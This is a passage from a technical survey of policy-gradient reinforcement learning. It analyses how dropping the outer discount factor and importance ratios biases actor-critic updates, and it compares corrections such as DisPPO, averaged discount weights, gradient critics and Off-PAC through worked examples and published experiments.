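The agent's performance on J_γ distinguishes the two failures. A short-sighted agent does well on J_γ, and the fault lies in choosing J_γ as the objective. In the pessimal example, the agent does as badly as possible on J_γ too, so a preference for early rewards cannot explain its behaviour.

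### Which premises the failure needs

The argument from a correct reward to the worst policy has four premises:

1. The reward is right, because always choosing a₁ maximises both returns.
2. The algorithm follows the exact expected update, with exact action values.
3. The first and second states share a parameter.
4. The update gives the second state's part a weight of 1, where the gradient of J_γ gives it a weight of 0.

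The outcome counts as a failure of the algorithm because the reward is correct, although that correctness does not help cause the outcome. A different reward could lead the same biased update to p = 1, but it would no longer represent what the designer wants. Because the calculation is exact, sampling noise and a poor critic cannot explain the failure either.

The wrong weight is necessary. With the correct weight of 0, the update is 2p(1 − p) and p rises to 1.

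Sharing is also necessary for the update to reach the worst discounted return. If the policy has separate probabilities p₁ and p₂ of choosing a₁ in the first two states, the update raises p₁ to 1 and lowers p₂ to 0. The discounted return reaches its maximum of 1, but the undiscounted return is 1 + 2 − 100 = −97, barely above the minimum. The policy is then short-sighted rather than the worst possible, which is hardly better for a designer who cares about J.

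Restoring the outer discount helps J here only because the two states share p. With γ = 0, the exact gradient gives the second state no weight, so a separate p₂ would never change. A shared p rises to 1 because a₁ is better in the first state, and a₁ also happens to be the right choice in the second.

The four premises are not enough, because the two states must also favour opposite actions with the right relative strengths. If the second state's immediate rewards were −0.5 and +0.5 instead of −2 and +2, its part of the update would be −p(1 − p). The first state's part would outweigh it, and p would rise to 1 despite the wrong weight.

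This condition is easy to state for two decisions m steps apart. Let the first state's part be A · p(1 − p) and the second state's part −B · p(1 − p), with A and B positive and all the effects of the inner discount included. The gradient of J_γ has the sign of A − γᵐB, and the update has the sign of A − B. They point in opposite directions only if

A < B < A/γᵐ.

With γ = 0.99 and decisions one step apart, B would have to exceed A by no more than about 1 per cent. If the decisions are 100 steps apart, B can be up to 2.7 times as large as A. The missing outer discount therefore matters most when early and late decisions conflict and are about 1/(1 − γ) or more steps apart.

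A discount factor of 0 is unusual, but Nota and Thomas note that long tasks can produce similar failures at 0.99 or higher. For example, suppose 100 steps separate the first and second decisions, another 1,000 separate the second decision from the reward of plus or minus 100, and no choice in between makes any difference. At γ = 0.99, the distant reward then adds less than 0.01 to the second state's −4. In units of p(1 − p), the update is −1.99, the gradient of J_γ is +0.54 and the gradient of J is +198. The update again drives p to 0, where this one-parameter policy has its lowest return under both objectives.

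Both delays are needed. If the second decision came fewer than 69 steps after the first, J_γ would be higher under a₂, and the result would be short-sightedness again. If the large reward came within 458 steps of the second decision, enough of it would remain after the inner discount for the update to go in the right direction.

### Why a table of separate parameters avoids the worst case

Wang and colleagues prove that the biased update still reaches the optimum of J_γ when the policy is tabular, for any positive constant step size. This holds whether the parameters are the action probabilities themselves, with each update projected back onto valid probabilities, or scores that a softmax turns into probabilities.

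As with the robot's separate p and q, a wrong positive weight changes how fast a state's parameters move but not their direction. For softmax scores, the biased update changes the score of action a in state s in proportion to

d(s) · π(a|s) · (Q(s, a) − V(s)),

where d(s) is now the undiscounted state distribution, scaled to sum to one. An action that is better than average in its state gains, and one that is worse than average loses, whatever the value of d(s). Since no other state uses these parameters, making better actions more likely in one state cannot make the policy worse in another.

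But the weight must not shrink too quickly. Wang and colleagues rely on a 2021 theorem by Laroche and Tachet des Combes, which requires the step sizes times the state weights to sum to infinity in every state. To guarantee this in episodic tasks, they assume that every policy eventually ends its episodes and that an episode can start in any nonterminal state. The weight of state s is then at least its starting probability divided by L, where L is an upper bound on the expected episode length under any policy. In continuing tasks, they instead assume that every policy keeps visiting every state without a fixed cycle.

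The assumption about starting states is strong, and the warehouse robot does not satisfy it because it always starts at the dock. Without this assumption, a policy may almost stop visiting a state before it has learned to act well there. This problem is not specific to the biased update, since states that the policy seldom reaches also contribute little to the exact gradient.

The theorem also concerns J_γ alone. In the pessimal example with separate parameters, the update does what the theorem promises and earns −97.

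Wang and colleagues also compare the speed of the biased update with that of an exact update whose state weights sum to one. For softmax tables with a single best action in each state, both errors eventually shrink in proportion to 1/t, where t counts updates. With equal step sizes, the ratio of the errors approaches

(error of biased update) / (error of exact update) → average over states of d_γ(s)/d(s),

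where d_γ is the scaled discounted state distribution and both distributions are those of the optimal policy. A ratio below 1 means that the biased update is faster.

The average counts every state once, however rarely the agent visits it. States that the agent reaches late have a ratio below 1, because discounting lowers their weight, so the biased update tends to do better when most states come late. Suppose nine episodes in ten start at an entrance, from which the optimal policy leads to one of nine rooms at random. The other episodes start in a random room, and every episode ends after the room. At γ = 0.5, the average ratio is 0.78, and the biased update ends up with about a fifth less error. With one room instead of nine, the average ratio is 1.02, and the exact update is slightly faster.

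Wang and colleagues tested the formula on two small tasks, varying the starting states so that each update was faster in one case. The measured ratios approached the predicted ones. But the comparison assumes that both updates use the same step size. Both errors are inversely proportional to the step size, so a modest change in tuning could reverse a 20% advantage.

### What the mismatch bounds cover

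For policies with shared parameters, Wang and colleagues have no such convergence theorem, only their bound on the gap between the two updates. It rests on a bound on the distance between the two state distributions. In episodic tasks, the absolute differences between d_γ(s) and d(s), added up over all states, come to at most

2L(1 − γ).

With γ = 0.99 and episodes of exactly 20 steps through 20 different states, the bound is 0.4 and the actual distance is about 0.05, so the two distributions are close.

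But two probability distributions can be at most 2 apart by this measure, so this bound, like the one on the gradient gap, is uninformative once L reaches 1/(1 − γ). In the 1,101-step version of the pessimal example, the bound is about 22, while the actual distance is about 1.4. L also has to cover every policy and starting state. If an agent usually finishes in 20 steps but some policy would take 10,000, L must be at least 10,000.

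If every decision in a long episode favours the same action, the wrong weights change only the size of the update, so longer episodes do not always cause more harm. The bounds do not account for whether states favour different actions, so they cannot be used to distinguish this case from the worst one.

Wang and colleagues guarantee that the biased updates keep returning to points with a small exact gradient, but even the worst policy can satisfy this guarantee. In the pessimal example, the exact gradient of J_γ is 2p(1 − p), which tends to zero as p falls to 0 and the policy approaches the worst one. A small gradient means only that small changes to the parameters would barely change the return, which is true of some very bad policies.

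### Fast mixing does not remove the bias

Continuing tasks have no episode length, so the corresponding bound depends on how quickly the starting state's influence fades. *A Unified Analysis of Importance-Corrected Momentum Actor-Critic over a Markovian Trajectory* (Dong, Su and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example with substantial bias even though that influence disappears immediately.

There are two states, 0 and 1, and two actions, also 0 and 1. The action becomes the next state, regardless of the current state. The process starts in state 0, and a single parameter sets the probability p of action 1 in both states. Action 0 gives no reward, while action 1 gives 1/4 in state 1 and −3/4 in state 0.

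Choosing action 1 instead of action 0 has two effects. It changes the immediate reward by s − 3/4, where s is the current state, and it puts the agent in state 1 for the next step, which is worth γp more than being in state 0. The update averages the sum of these effects over states and multiplies it by p(1 − p). In the long run, the agent spends a share p of its time in state 1. With discounting from the start in state 0, the share is only γp. This gives

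biased update: p(1 − p)(p + γp − 3/4)

exact gradient: p(1 − p)(2γp − 3/4),

where the exact gradient is that of the discounted return multiplied by 1 − γ. At γ = 1/2 and p = 1/2, the biased update is 0 and the exact gradient is −1/16. An algorithm that followed the biased update would stop at a point where the discounted return can still improve.

This stopping point is unstable because the biased update lowers p when p is below 1/2 and raises it when p is above 1/2. The exact gradient switches direction in the same way at p = 3/4. Starting from p = 0.6, the exact gradient therefore takes p to 0, which gives the best scaled discounted return, 0. The biased update instead takes p to 1, where that return is −0.25.

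The biased outcome has the higher average reward, which is 0.25 at p = 1 and 0 at p = 0. But the biased update does not follow the gradient of average reward either. The dividing line for average reward is at p = 3/8, yet from p = 0.45 the biased update moves the agent away from p = 1, where average reward is highest.

In this task the bias comes from the starting state, which has a large weight in the discounted objective J_γ, while the long-run distribution does not depend on it. Fast mixing makes later behaviour independent of the starting state, but only a discount factor near 1 removes that state's weight in J_γ.

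### Shared parameters with little harm

Shared parameters do not always lead to extreme outcomes. In *Revisiting Estimation Bias in Policy Gradients for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Pan, Ye and colleagues (2023) study "state alias", in which an agent cannot easily tell two states apart and has to act similarly in both. In their example, the agent must choose a₁ in the first state to reach the second, then a₂ to earn a reward of 1. Any other choice ends the episode with no reward. The probabilities of a₁ in the two states, p and q, may differ by at most ε, which is less than γ.

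The discounted return is γp(1 − q), so the agent wants p high and q low, and does best with q = p − ε. The first state's part of the gradient is then γ(1 − p + ε), and the second state's part is −1 times the weight of that state. The correct weight is γp, but the biased update uses p. Setting each sum to zero gives

exact gradient: p = (1 + ε)/2

biased update: p = γ(1 + ε)/(1 + γ).

The exact solution maximises both the discounted and the undiscounted return, so the bias cannot be defended here as serving either objective. Too much weight on the second state makes the agent choose a₂ too often, including in the first state, where a₂ ends the episode. The biased policy achieves a fraction 4γ/(1 + γ)² of the best return for any ε.

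| γ | Biased limit of p when ε = 0 (best: 0.5) | Share of the best return |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.333 | 88.9% |
| 0.9 | 0.474 | 99.7% |
| 0.99 | 0.497 | 99.997% |

Pan and colleagues describe the biased policy as highly suboptimal, which is hard to reconcile with their own formula at commonly used discount factors. The formula gives a loss of ((1 − γ)/(1 + γ))², which is negligible when γ is close to 1. They also present the case ε = 0 as Nota and Thomas's example, but the two tasks behave very differently.

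The two examples differ in how the conflict between the states changes as the policy moves. In the state-alias task, the second state's contribution to the update grows with p and the first state's shrinks, so the two balance at an intermediate value. A slightly wrong weight shifts that balance a little, and near the optimum the resulting loss in return is even smaller. The robot that cannot distinguish the dock from the shelf is an example of this case. In the pessimal example, both contributions are fixed multiples of p(1 − p), so they never balance at an intermediate p. The larger one determines the direction of the update at every value of p, so a wrong weight that changes which is larger sends the policy to the opposite extreme.

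Wang and colleagues give an example where sharing a parameter across states does no harm. An agent on a four-by-four grid tries to reach either of two opposite corners while a wind sometimes pushes it right or down. The same parameter controls how often the agent moves up or right rather than down or left in every cell. The biased update reached the same best value as the exact update, and reached it faster.

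The layout makes this a weak test, however. Reflecting the grid about the diagonal through the two goal corners swaps up with left and right with down, which reverses the sign of the parameter. If the starting cells are also symmetric about that diagonal, both updates must be zero when the parameter is 0, whatever the discount factor, so the bias cannot move that stationary point. The example shows that sharing alone is not enough to cause harm, but it does not show that the harm is rare.

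### How much real policies share

The example's use of a single probability for every state looks contrived. Nota and Thomas reply that neural networks and agents with limited observations reliably share parameters across states, but their example also requires the network to be unable to distinguish the conflicting states, or at least slow to learn to distinguish them. If the network can represent different behaviour in the two states, early updates may shift both in the same direction and later ones may separate them.

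Pan and colleagues looked for signs of this in the Inverted Pendulum task, in which an agent balances a pole. They trained a small network to an average return of 195 out of a possible 200. They then fed one set of recorded states through networks from different stages of training and projected each network's internal features onto two dimensions. Early in training, states that called for different actions were mixed together, but in the trained network the features matched the actions much more closely.

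This suggests that sharing is strongest early in training, when the network has not yet learned which differences between states matter. But the evidence is indirect. States that overlap in a two-dimensional projection may be well separated in the full set of features, and the projection does not measure how much an update for one state changes the policy in another. It also does not show whether the overlapping states occur at very different times in an episode. The missing outer discount would favour one over the other only if they did.

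## What restoring the outer discount costs

The direct fix is to multiply the update for step t by γᵗ. This adds almost no computation, since the algorithm only has to store the time step with each state and action, but it means that data from late in a long episode has little effect on learning. At γ = 0.99, the weight is about 0.0066 at step 500 and 0.00004 at step 1,000, and the first 69 steps of a long episode receive half of the total weight.

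If the contributions of different steps are independent and equally noisy, an average weighted by γᵗ is as noisy as a plain average over (Σₜ γᵗ)² / Σₜ γ²ᵗ steps. For a 1,000-step episode, that is about 199 steps at γ = 0.99 and 19 at γ = 0.9. At γ = 0.999 it is about 924, so the discount adds little noise, but the bias from dropping it is usually smaller too.

Discarding late steps does not necessarily hurt learning for the discounted objective J_γ. With γ = 0.99, rewards after step 500 hardly affect J_γ, and if the agent meets entirely new situations there, it learns little from them about how to act at the beginning. Restoring γᵗ is wasteful when late states resemble early ones. A walking robot repeats much the same movements throughout an episode and could improve its gait from each repetition, but γᵗ discards nearly all of the later ones. Restoring γᵗ also causes a problem for a designer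 who cares about the undiscounted return J, because the update in a state that the agent reaches only at step 1,000 is about 23,000 times smaller than it would be at the start.

### DisPPO against PPO

*A Deeper Look at Discounting Mismatch in Actor-Critic Algorithms* tested PPO with the outer discount restored, a variant called DisPPO. It compared the two algorithms on 12 tasks, each combining a discount factor with one of two simulated robots, Ant and HalfCheetah. Episodes lasted at most 1,000 steps, each result was an average over 30 runs, and each algorithm had its own tuned learning rates. Even on discounted return, which DisPPO is designed to maximise, ordinary PPO did better in 8 of the 12 tasks.

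Minibatch sampling may cause part of the trouble. Both algorithms draw random minibatches of 64 steps from a batch of 2,048. At γ = 0.9, the first 10 steps of a 1,000-step episode carry 65% of the weight but make up 1% of the data, so roughly half of DisPPO's minibatches contain none of them.

The paper proposes a different explanation, representation learning. The lower layers of a neural network turn observations into features, and late steps can improve those features even when they hardly matter to the objective. A third algorithm, AuxPPO, tests this idea with two policies that share their lower layers. One policy chooses the agent's actions and learns from each step with weight γᵗ, as in DisPPO. The other never acts and learns with the remaining weight, 1 − γᵗ. Late steps can therefore influence the agent's behaviour almost only through the shared layers.

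AuxPPO improved on DisPPO in all eight tasks where PPO had done better, and in five of them it roughly matched PPO by the end of training. But the paper calls the improvement unclear for Ant at discount factors of 0.95, 0.93 and 0.9, and conjectures that the factor γᵗ makes the acting policy learn too slowly there. Its conclusion that PPO's advantage comes mainly from representation learning is therefore better supported for some tasks than for others.

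A second experiment changed the tasks to make late steps misleading. Once γᵗ fell below 0.05, after about 300 steps at γ = 0.99, the reward changed sign, so the robot was penalized for behavior that had earned reward before. Late rewards still had little effect on the discounted return. In 10 of the 12 altered tasks, DisPPO and AuxPPO beat PPO by a large margin.

The policy received the time step as an input, so it could in principle have learned a separate behaviour for each phase, but PPO evidently did not separate them well enough. As in Nota and Thomas's pessimal example, early and late steps require opposite behaviour, and the same parameters control both. The experiment shows that this conflict can cause harm in a neural network of ordinary size, with two hidden layers of 64 units. However, the task was deliberately designed to contain the conflict, so the experiment doesn't show how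 often it occurs in real tasks.

### Averaging the discount over visits

Che, Vasan and Mahmood (2023), in *Correcting discount-factor mismatch in on-policy policy gradient methods*, try to remove the bias without wasting so much data. Suppose an agent visits the same state at steps 0 and 100. At γ = 0.99, the direct repair gives the two visits weights of 1 and 0.37. Che and colleagues give both the average, 0.68. The expected update stays the same because the total weight is unchanged and neither the policy nor the action values in a state depend on the time. If the two visits are equally noisy, the even weights reduce the variance by about 18%.

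The average of this weight over all visits to a state s, multiplied by a constant, equals d_γ(s)/d(s), the ratio of the discounted to the undiscounted state distribution. This ratio acts as an importance ratio for states instead of actions. Che and colleagues prove that multiplying the uncorrected update by it gives the exact gradient in continuing tasks.

A large task has too many states for the algorithm to average γᵗ over the visits to each one, so a second neural network learns the weight. It takes a state as input and predicts γᵗ, where t is the step at which the state was visited. The prediction with the smallest mean squared error is the average of γᵗ over the state's visits, which is the required weight up to a constant. This method requires training an extra network, whose errors introduce some bias of their own.

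The method helps only when states recur or resemble one another. If the state includes the time step, as in the DisPPO experiments, no state occurs at two different times, so a perfectly trained network would predict γᵗ itself and the method would provide no benefit.

The theoretical guarantee is also weak. On a grid of 81 cells at γ = 0.99, it takes about 1,500 runs of 300 steps under a single policy to guarantee, with 95% probability, that each cell's share of the total weight is within 0.1 of the correct value, though the average share is only 0.012. In practice, Che and colleagues tune the batch size like any other setting.

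In their simplest test, the agent alternates between two states regardless of its actions. One action earns 1 in the first state and −1 in the second, and the other action earns the reverse. The policy must use the same action probabilities in both states. Since the agent spends half its time in each, the two parts of the uncorrected update cancel for every policy, and the agent learns nothing. With discounting, the first state counts for more, so the best policy always takes the action that earns 1 there. At γ = 0.9, that policy has a discounted return of 0.53. Given the true action values, agents with either correction learned this policy, and the averaged correction was faster. But every policy in this task has an average reward of zero, so the correction matters only if the designer values earlier reward more.

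On a nine-by-nine grid with episodes of 500 steps, Che and colleagues could calculate the discounted state distribution exactly and compare it with the weights each method gave the states. The averaged correction had a smaller error than either γᵗ or no correction, and a smaller variance than γᵗ. Since γᵗ is correct on average, its larger error presumably comes from limited data.

Che and colleagues then added each correction to a basic actor-critic algorithm and ran it 10 times on each of three standard control tasks. The averaged correction learned faster than the alternatives on CartPole and a continuous version of Mountain Car, and all three versions did about equally well on Acrobot. With PPO, again over 10 runs, γᵗ lowered the final return on simulated robots, as it had in the DisPPO experiments. The averaged correction did as well as ordinary PPO on four robots and better on two further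 tasks that they had specifically chosen.

| Task | Distance between starting states and visited states | Averaged correction compared with ordinary PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.06 | about equal |
| Walker | 0.06 | about equal |
| HalfCheetah | 0.10 | about equal |
| Point Mass | 0.27 | better |
| Swimmer | 0.28 | about equal |
| Mountain Car | 0.56 | better |

The distance in the table is a rough substitute for the size of the bias, which could not be computed for these tasks. A large distance is necessary for a large bias but does not guarantee one, which may be why Swimmer shows no benefit. On a real robotic arm learning to reach a target, both corrections slightly outperformed ordinary PPO, so even the γᵗ factor does not always hurt performance.

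### A critic for the gradient

The weights γᵗ arise because the derivation of the policy gradient theorem expands ∇Q, the gradient of the action value, step by step. An algorithm can avoid both these weights and the discounted state distribution by learning ∇Q directly. This gradient satisfies a recursive equation like the one for ordinary action values, so the same temporal-difference methods can estimate it. *A Temporal-Difference Approach to Policy Gradient Estimation* (Tosatto, Patterson et al., 2022) calls the learned estimate a gradient critic.

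In the warehouse robot example, the value at the shelf is 3q, so its derivative with respect to q is 3. One step earlier, in the aisle, the derivative of the action value is 3γ. At the dock, the derivative of the action value for driving on is 3γ². The robot drives on with probability 1 − p, so the derivative of J_γ with respect to q is 3γ²(1 − p), as before. The recursion produces the factor γ², so the algorithm doesn't need to weight the shelf by when the robot arrives there.

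The algorithm therefore needs only the starting states and its two critics, one for Q and one for ∇Q, to form the update. The critics can learn from data collected at any time in an episode or under another policy. Tosatto and colleagues prove that the estimate is unbiased however the data were sampled, provided that certain realizability conditions hold. Roughly, the critics must be able to represent the functions they estimate. In their experiments with off-policy data, the method achieved a better trade-off between bias and variance than the alternatives.

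∇Q is hard to predict because it has one component for every policy parameter. Two hidden layers of 64 units have 4,096 connections between them, so even for a small network, a gradient critic has to predict more than 4,000 numbers for each state and action. Errors in those predictions go directly into the update, so bias from an inaccurate critic replaces the bias from the missing factor.

### Smaller steps in place of a correction

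Pan and colleagues looked for remedies among techniques that practitioners already use. They limited episodes in simulated control tasks to 200 steps, estimated action values from complete returns and trained small networks with plain gradient steps. Without any of the remedies, the biased update did much worse than the unbiased one on Inverted Pendulum and Reacher. On Swimmer, Hopper and Inverted Double Pendulum, both versions soon stopped improving, so their final returns are weak evidence about the bias.

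Three changes removed most of the gap in an experiment with 20 runs: lowering the learning rate, adding a penalty for moving the action probabilities far from those of the current policy, and using RMSProp or Adam, optimisers that divide each parameter's step by the typical size of its recent gradients. Momentum, which averages successive gradients, hardly helped on its own.

These remedies probably fixed instability, but none of them changes where the expected biased update is zero. In the pessimal example, a smaller learning rate only delays reaching the worst policy, and RMSProp only multiplies the update by a positive number. The penalty's gradient is zero at the current policy, so the penalty limits how far an update goes without changing its initial direction.

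Unless Pan and colleagues rescaled the weights when they restored the discount, at least part of the harm they attribute to bias may have come from steps that were too large. At γ = 0.99, the average of γᵗ over 200 steps is 0.43, so restoring the discount more than halves the average weight. They gave both versions the same settings, and halving the learning rate was enough to bring the biased version level with the corrected one on Inverted Pendulum.

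They also measured the effect of the bias directly by updating the same policy with and without the bias at each stage of training and comparing the results. RMSProp combined with the penalty brought the two policies closer together in all five tasks. But any technique that keeps both policies near their common starting point will do that, whether or not it corrects the bias.

### Small networks with rescaled weights

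In their neural-network experiments, Wang and colleagues rescaled the γᵗ weights so the weights alone did not shrink the corrected update. They compared this update with the biased one over 10 runs per setting, using plain gradient steps, and reported discounted returns.

CliffWalking is a continuing task on a four-by-four grid. The reward is −0.1 for an ordinary step, −5 for falling off the cliff, and 10 for reaching the goal. After falling or reaching the goal, the agent returns to the start. FrozenLake's grid is also four-by-four, but the agent moves as intended only 80% of the time, and an episode ends at the goal or in a hole. In Acrobot, a two-link arm has to swing its tip above a given height, and the states are continuous.

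At the lower discount factors tested, the biased update sometimes learned faster than the corrected one, though in some CliffWalking settings the corrected update improved faster at first. As γ approached 1, the learning curves generally became more alike and the two gradient estimates grew closer.

The exception in CliffWalking shows that wasted data cannot be the only thing that decides which update learns faster. The corrected update was sometimes ahead there, even though γᵗ wastes most of the data. The agent keeps returning to the start, but the step count rises until the run is cut off after 1,000 steps, so γᵗ gives almost no weight to anything after the first few returns to the start. At γ = 0.9, a batch of 2,048 steps would carry only about as much information as 60 equally weighted ones.

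### Why the omission often works

One explanation for the success of the uncorrected update is that it is closer to the gradient of the undiscounted return. That may help in many applications, but it is no advantage in itself when performance is measured by discounted return. It therefore cannot explain why PPO beat DisPPO on that measure in 8 of 12 tasks, or why the biased update sometimes learned faster in Wang and colleagues' experiments.

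The flipped rewards give better evidence that late data is useful. PPO gives late steps the same weight in the original and altered tasks, but it wins most of the original tasks and loses nearly all of the altered ones. If its advantage came from larger updates or less noisy averages, it should have appeared in both. The tasks differed in whether what the agent learned from late steps was also right early in the episode.

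AuxPPO separates two ways late steps could help: improving the shared features and training the acting policy directly. In the five tasks where it matched PPO, better features appear to be enough. In the other three, PPO may also have benefited from direct training on late steps, although slow learning in AuxPPO would produce the same result.

Che and colleagues' averaged correction aims at the same expected update as γᵗ but with less variance, and it avoided the loss of performance on the simulated robots. This also fits the explanation by data, but the correction may have had little effect on these tasks. If a running robot looks much the same early and late in an episode, the network will predict nearly the same weight for every state. A constant weight only changes the step size, so the corrected algorithm would be almost identical to ordinary PPO. The results on Point Mass and Mountain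 Car are more informative because the correction did change the outcome there.

The experiments suggest that omitting the outer discount helps when late steps require the same behaviour as early ones, but is risky when they require different behaviour. Comparing PPO with DisPPO on a new task would show which update performs better there, but better performance from PPO would not show that its update is unbiased.

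### Removing the inner discount instead

Setting γ = 1 everywhere is another exact option for a designer who wants the undiscounted return. The outer discount is then 1 at every step, so late data keeps its full weight. The drawback is instead that the critic has to predict rewards over the whole remaining episode.

*A Deeper Look at Discounting Mismatch in Actor-Critic Algorithms* found, in tests on six simulated robots, that the advantage of discount factors below 1 went beyond lower variance. Letting the critic average over several sampled next steps from each state should make its training less noisy, but at γ = 1 this significantly reduced performance in four of the six tasks. At γ = 0.99, the extra samples did little damage. The critic apparently made worse predictions at γ = 1 for states on which it had not trained.

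A further experiment used no discounting and varied H, the number of future rewards whose sum the critic predicted. The best H was usually shorter than the full episode. But when the network always had to predict the sums for every horizon up to 1,024 steps, and so had to learn features for long horizons whatever H was, the longest horizon was almost always among the best. This suggests that short horizons had done better because their features are easier to learn, not just because they involve less noise. For these robots, exactness has a drawback under either objective, because the outer discount wastes late data and a discount factor of 1 makes the critic harder to train.

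## Learning from another policy's data without importance sampling

The outer discount matters even when a policy collects its own data. When a separate behaviour policy b collects the data, the exact update also needs importance ratios. An algorithm can leave out only some of these ratios, and the damage depends on which ones.

### Before, at and after the action

Write ρₜ for the importance ratio π(Aₜ|Sₜ)/b(Aₜ|Sₜ) at step t. The full correction for the score at step t and the reward at a later step k splits into three parts:

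(ρ₀ · … · ρₜ₋₁) · ρₜ · (ρₜ₊₁ · … · ρₖ).

The ratios before step t correct for which states b visited. They give little weight to a visit if b reached the state through actions that π would rarely take. Their product, averaged over all the ways b can reach state s at step t, equals the probability that π is in s at that step divided by the probability that b is. *Trajectory-Aware Policy Optimization* (2026) splits the exact correction into a state-distribution ratio and an action ratio. The current ratio ρₜ corrects for how often b chose the action, and the later ratios correct for the actions that affected the rest of the return.

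An update without the earlier ratios still pushes the policy in the right direction for each state taken alone, but it weights the states by b's visits:

Σₛ d_b(s) Σₐ ∇π(a|s) Q(s, a),

where d_b is b's state distribution. Without the current ratio, the inner sum becomes Σₐ b(a|s) ∇log π(a|s) Q(s, a), which reinforces an action more if b takes it often. Without the later ratios, Q(s, a) turns into the expected return from taking action a once and then following b.

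The warehouse robot example shows how different these errors are. Suppose γ = 1 and the robot learns from the logs of an earlier controller, which lifted the light box in half of its jobs and the heavy box on a tenth of its visits to the shelf. The robot lifts with probability p at the dock and, separately, with probability q at the shelf. In every case q rises to 1, but p does not always fall to 0 as it should.

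| Missing ratios | Where p settles | Return of the learned policy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 3 |
| Earlier | 0 | 3 |
| Current | 0.25 | 2.5 |
| Later | 1 | 1 |
| All | 0.77 | 1.46 |

The importance ratios for later actions matter most here. The old controller earned 0.3 on average when it drove on from the dock, which is less than the reward for the light box. Without the later ratios, the robot learns to lift every heavy box it meets, but the update at the dock still uses 0.3 as the value of driving on, so the robot stops driving on.

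A critic that learns to estimate the target policy's values from b's data can replace the later ratios. Many off-policy algorithms use such a critic, but they still have to handle the current and earlier ratios.

### Imitation weighted by reward

A task with one state and one step isolates the current ratio, since nothing comes before or after the action. The behaviour policy picks action a₁ with probability 0.9 and a₂ with probability 0.1. The rewards are 1 for a₁ and 2 for a₂. If the target policy picks a₁ with probability p = σ(θ), the score is 1 − p for a₁ and −p for a₂, and the expected updates are

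uncorrected: 0.9 · 1 · (1 − p) + 0.1 · 2 · (−p) = 0.9 − 1.1p

corrected: p · 1 · (1 − p) + (1 − p) · 2 · (−p) = −p(1 − p).

The corrected update is negative for every p, so the policy moves to a₂ and earns 2. The uncorrected update is positive when p is below 9/11 and negative above it, so the policy settles at p = 9/11, or about 0.82, and mostly takes the worse action. Its average reward is 1.18, compared with 1.1 for the behaviour policy. A policy that starts by choosing the two actions equally often earns 1.5, so the uncorrected update would make it worse.

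This update is imitation weighted by reward. Plain imitation raises the log-probability of each recorded action. Its expected update in this example is 0.9 − p, which reaches zero when the policy matches b. Multiplying each record by its reward changes the expected update to 0.9 − 1.1p. If rewards are positive, the policy settles at probabilities proportional to b(a) times each action's reward. The odds of a₂ against a₁ rise from 1:9 to 2:9 because a₂'s reward is twice a₁'s. The policy would prefer a₂ only if a₂'s reward were more than nine times a₁'s.

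Unlike the discount-dropped update, 0.9 − 1.1p is the exact gradient of an objective, 0.9 log p + 0.2 log(1 − p). This does not help the designer, because the objective is not expected reward. Adding the same number to both rewards also changes the objective, although it does not change which action is better.

Fresh data would eventually solve the problem. If each learned policy collected the data for the next round, the odds of choosing a₂ would double every round, from 2:9 to 4:9, 8:9 and 16:9, and the policy would favor a₂ in the fourth. A fixed log allows only the first round, which leaves the odds at 2:9.

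An experiment with a large retrieval system fits this account. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) compares models trained on logged data with and without importance weights. The model trained without them better reproduced the logged actions that had led to the highest returns, but it did worse on three estimates of the new policy's value. Using a single ratio as the weight was not enough either. The value estimates come from logged data, so they are weaker evidence than a live trial.

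### Why algorithms drop the ratios

Keep the same behaviour policy, and let the target policy choose each action half of the time. The ratio is then 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, for a₁ and 0.5/0.1 = 5 for a₂. Its average over b's actions is 1, as it must be, and its second moment, the average of its square, is

0.9 · 0.56² + 0.1 · 5² ≈ 2.78.

That is manageable for one decision, but for 20 such independent decisions, the second moment of the product of the weights is 2.78²⁰, or about 7.5 × 10⁸. Estimating even the average weight, which is known to be 1, with a standard error of 0.1 would take about 75 billion episodes.

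Most episodes have very little weight. In 20 steps, the behaviour policy most often picks a₂ twice, which gives the episode a weight of about 0.0006. Episodes with at least ten choices of a₂ make up only about 7 in a million but account for 59% of the total weight. A log of 10,000 episodes will probably contain none of them. The weighted estimate may then be stable from one log to the next but far too small, until a log includes one of these episodes and it outweighs all the others combined.

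Keeping only the current ratio holds the second moment at 2.78 for any episode length. This is why, as *Trajectory-Aware Policy Optimization* observes, practical methods often correct the action and not the state. The same paper notes that small differences between the two policies accumulate along an episode, so the omitted part of the correction grows with episode length, as does the variance it would add. *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that raw ratios make training unstable, so practical methods also bound the ratios they keep, which brings back some bias.

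There may be little room for a weight that is easier to compute and just as sound. Researchers have long known that the product of ratios over a whole episode recovers the on-policy gradient on average. *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (2026) proves a converse for a broad class of updates that multiply each episode by some weight. The result applies to updates without KL regularisation, a penalty for moving away from a reference policy. It requires less than unbiasedness, since the update may differ from the true gradient at some policies.

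### The off-policy actor-critic

The best-known algorithm that drops the earlier ratios is Off-PAC. Degris, White and Sutton (2012), in *Off-Policy Actor-Critic*, presented it as the first actor-critic method for off-policy learning. It keeps the current ratio and trains a critic to estimate the target policy's values. Its objective is

J_b = Σₛ d_b(s) V(s),

where d_b is the share of time that the behaviour policy spends in each state in the long run and V is the value under the target policy.

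*Off-Policy Actor-Critic with Emphatic Weightings* (Graves, Imani and colleagues, 2021) calls this the excursions objective because it measures how well the target policy would do if it took over from b at a random moment. This objective suits an agent that learns many skills from one stream of experience and may start any of them while doing something else, but it is less suited to a policy that will replace b altogether and so begin at the start states.

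Off-PAC does not follow the gradient of J_b either. By the product rule, the gradient is

Σₛ d_b(s) Σₐ [∇π(a|s) Q(s, a) + π(a|s) ∇Q(s, a)].

Degris and colleagues omitted the second term because ∇Q is hard to estimate step by step from off-policy data. The remaining term is the update without earlier ratios. Graves and colleagues call this update a semi-gradient.

The paper originally claimed that a small enough step along the semi-gradient never lowers J_b, for any differentiable policy. It also claimed that the semi-gradient is zero wherever the true gradient is zero. A correction notice in the appendix limits the theory to tabular policies and credits Hamid Reza Maei with finding the problem.

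The faulty proof compares the old and new policies one step at a time. At the first step, the states follow d_b, and the new policy's choices are better on average over those states. But the target policy's action then determines the next state, so the states at the second step no longer follow d_b. When states share parameters, a change that helps on average over d_b may hurt on average over these next states, so the proof's next inequality does not follow. According to the notice, the semi-gradient is also not the gradient of any objective, so updates that follow it may have no stable point.

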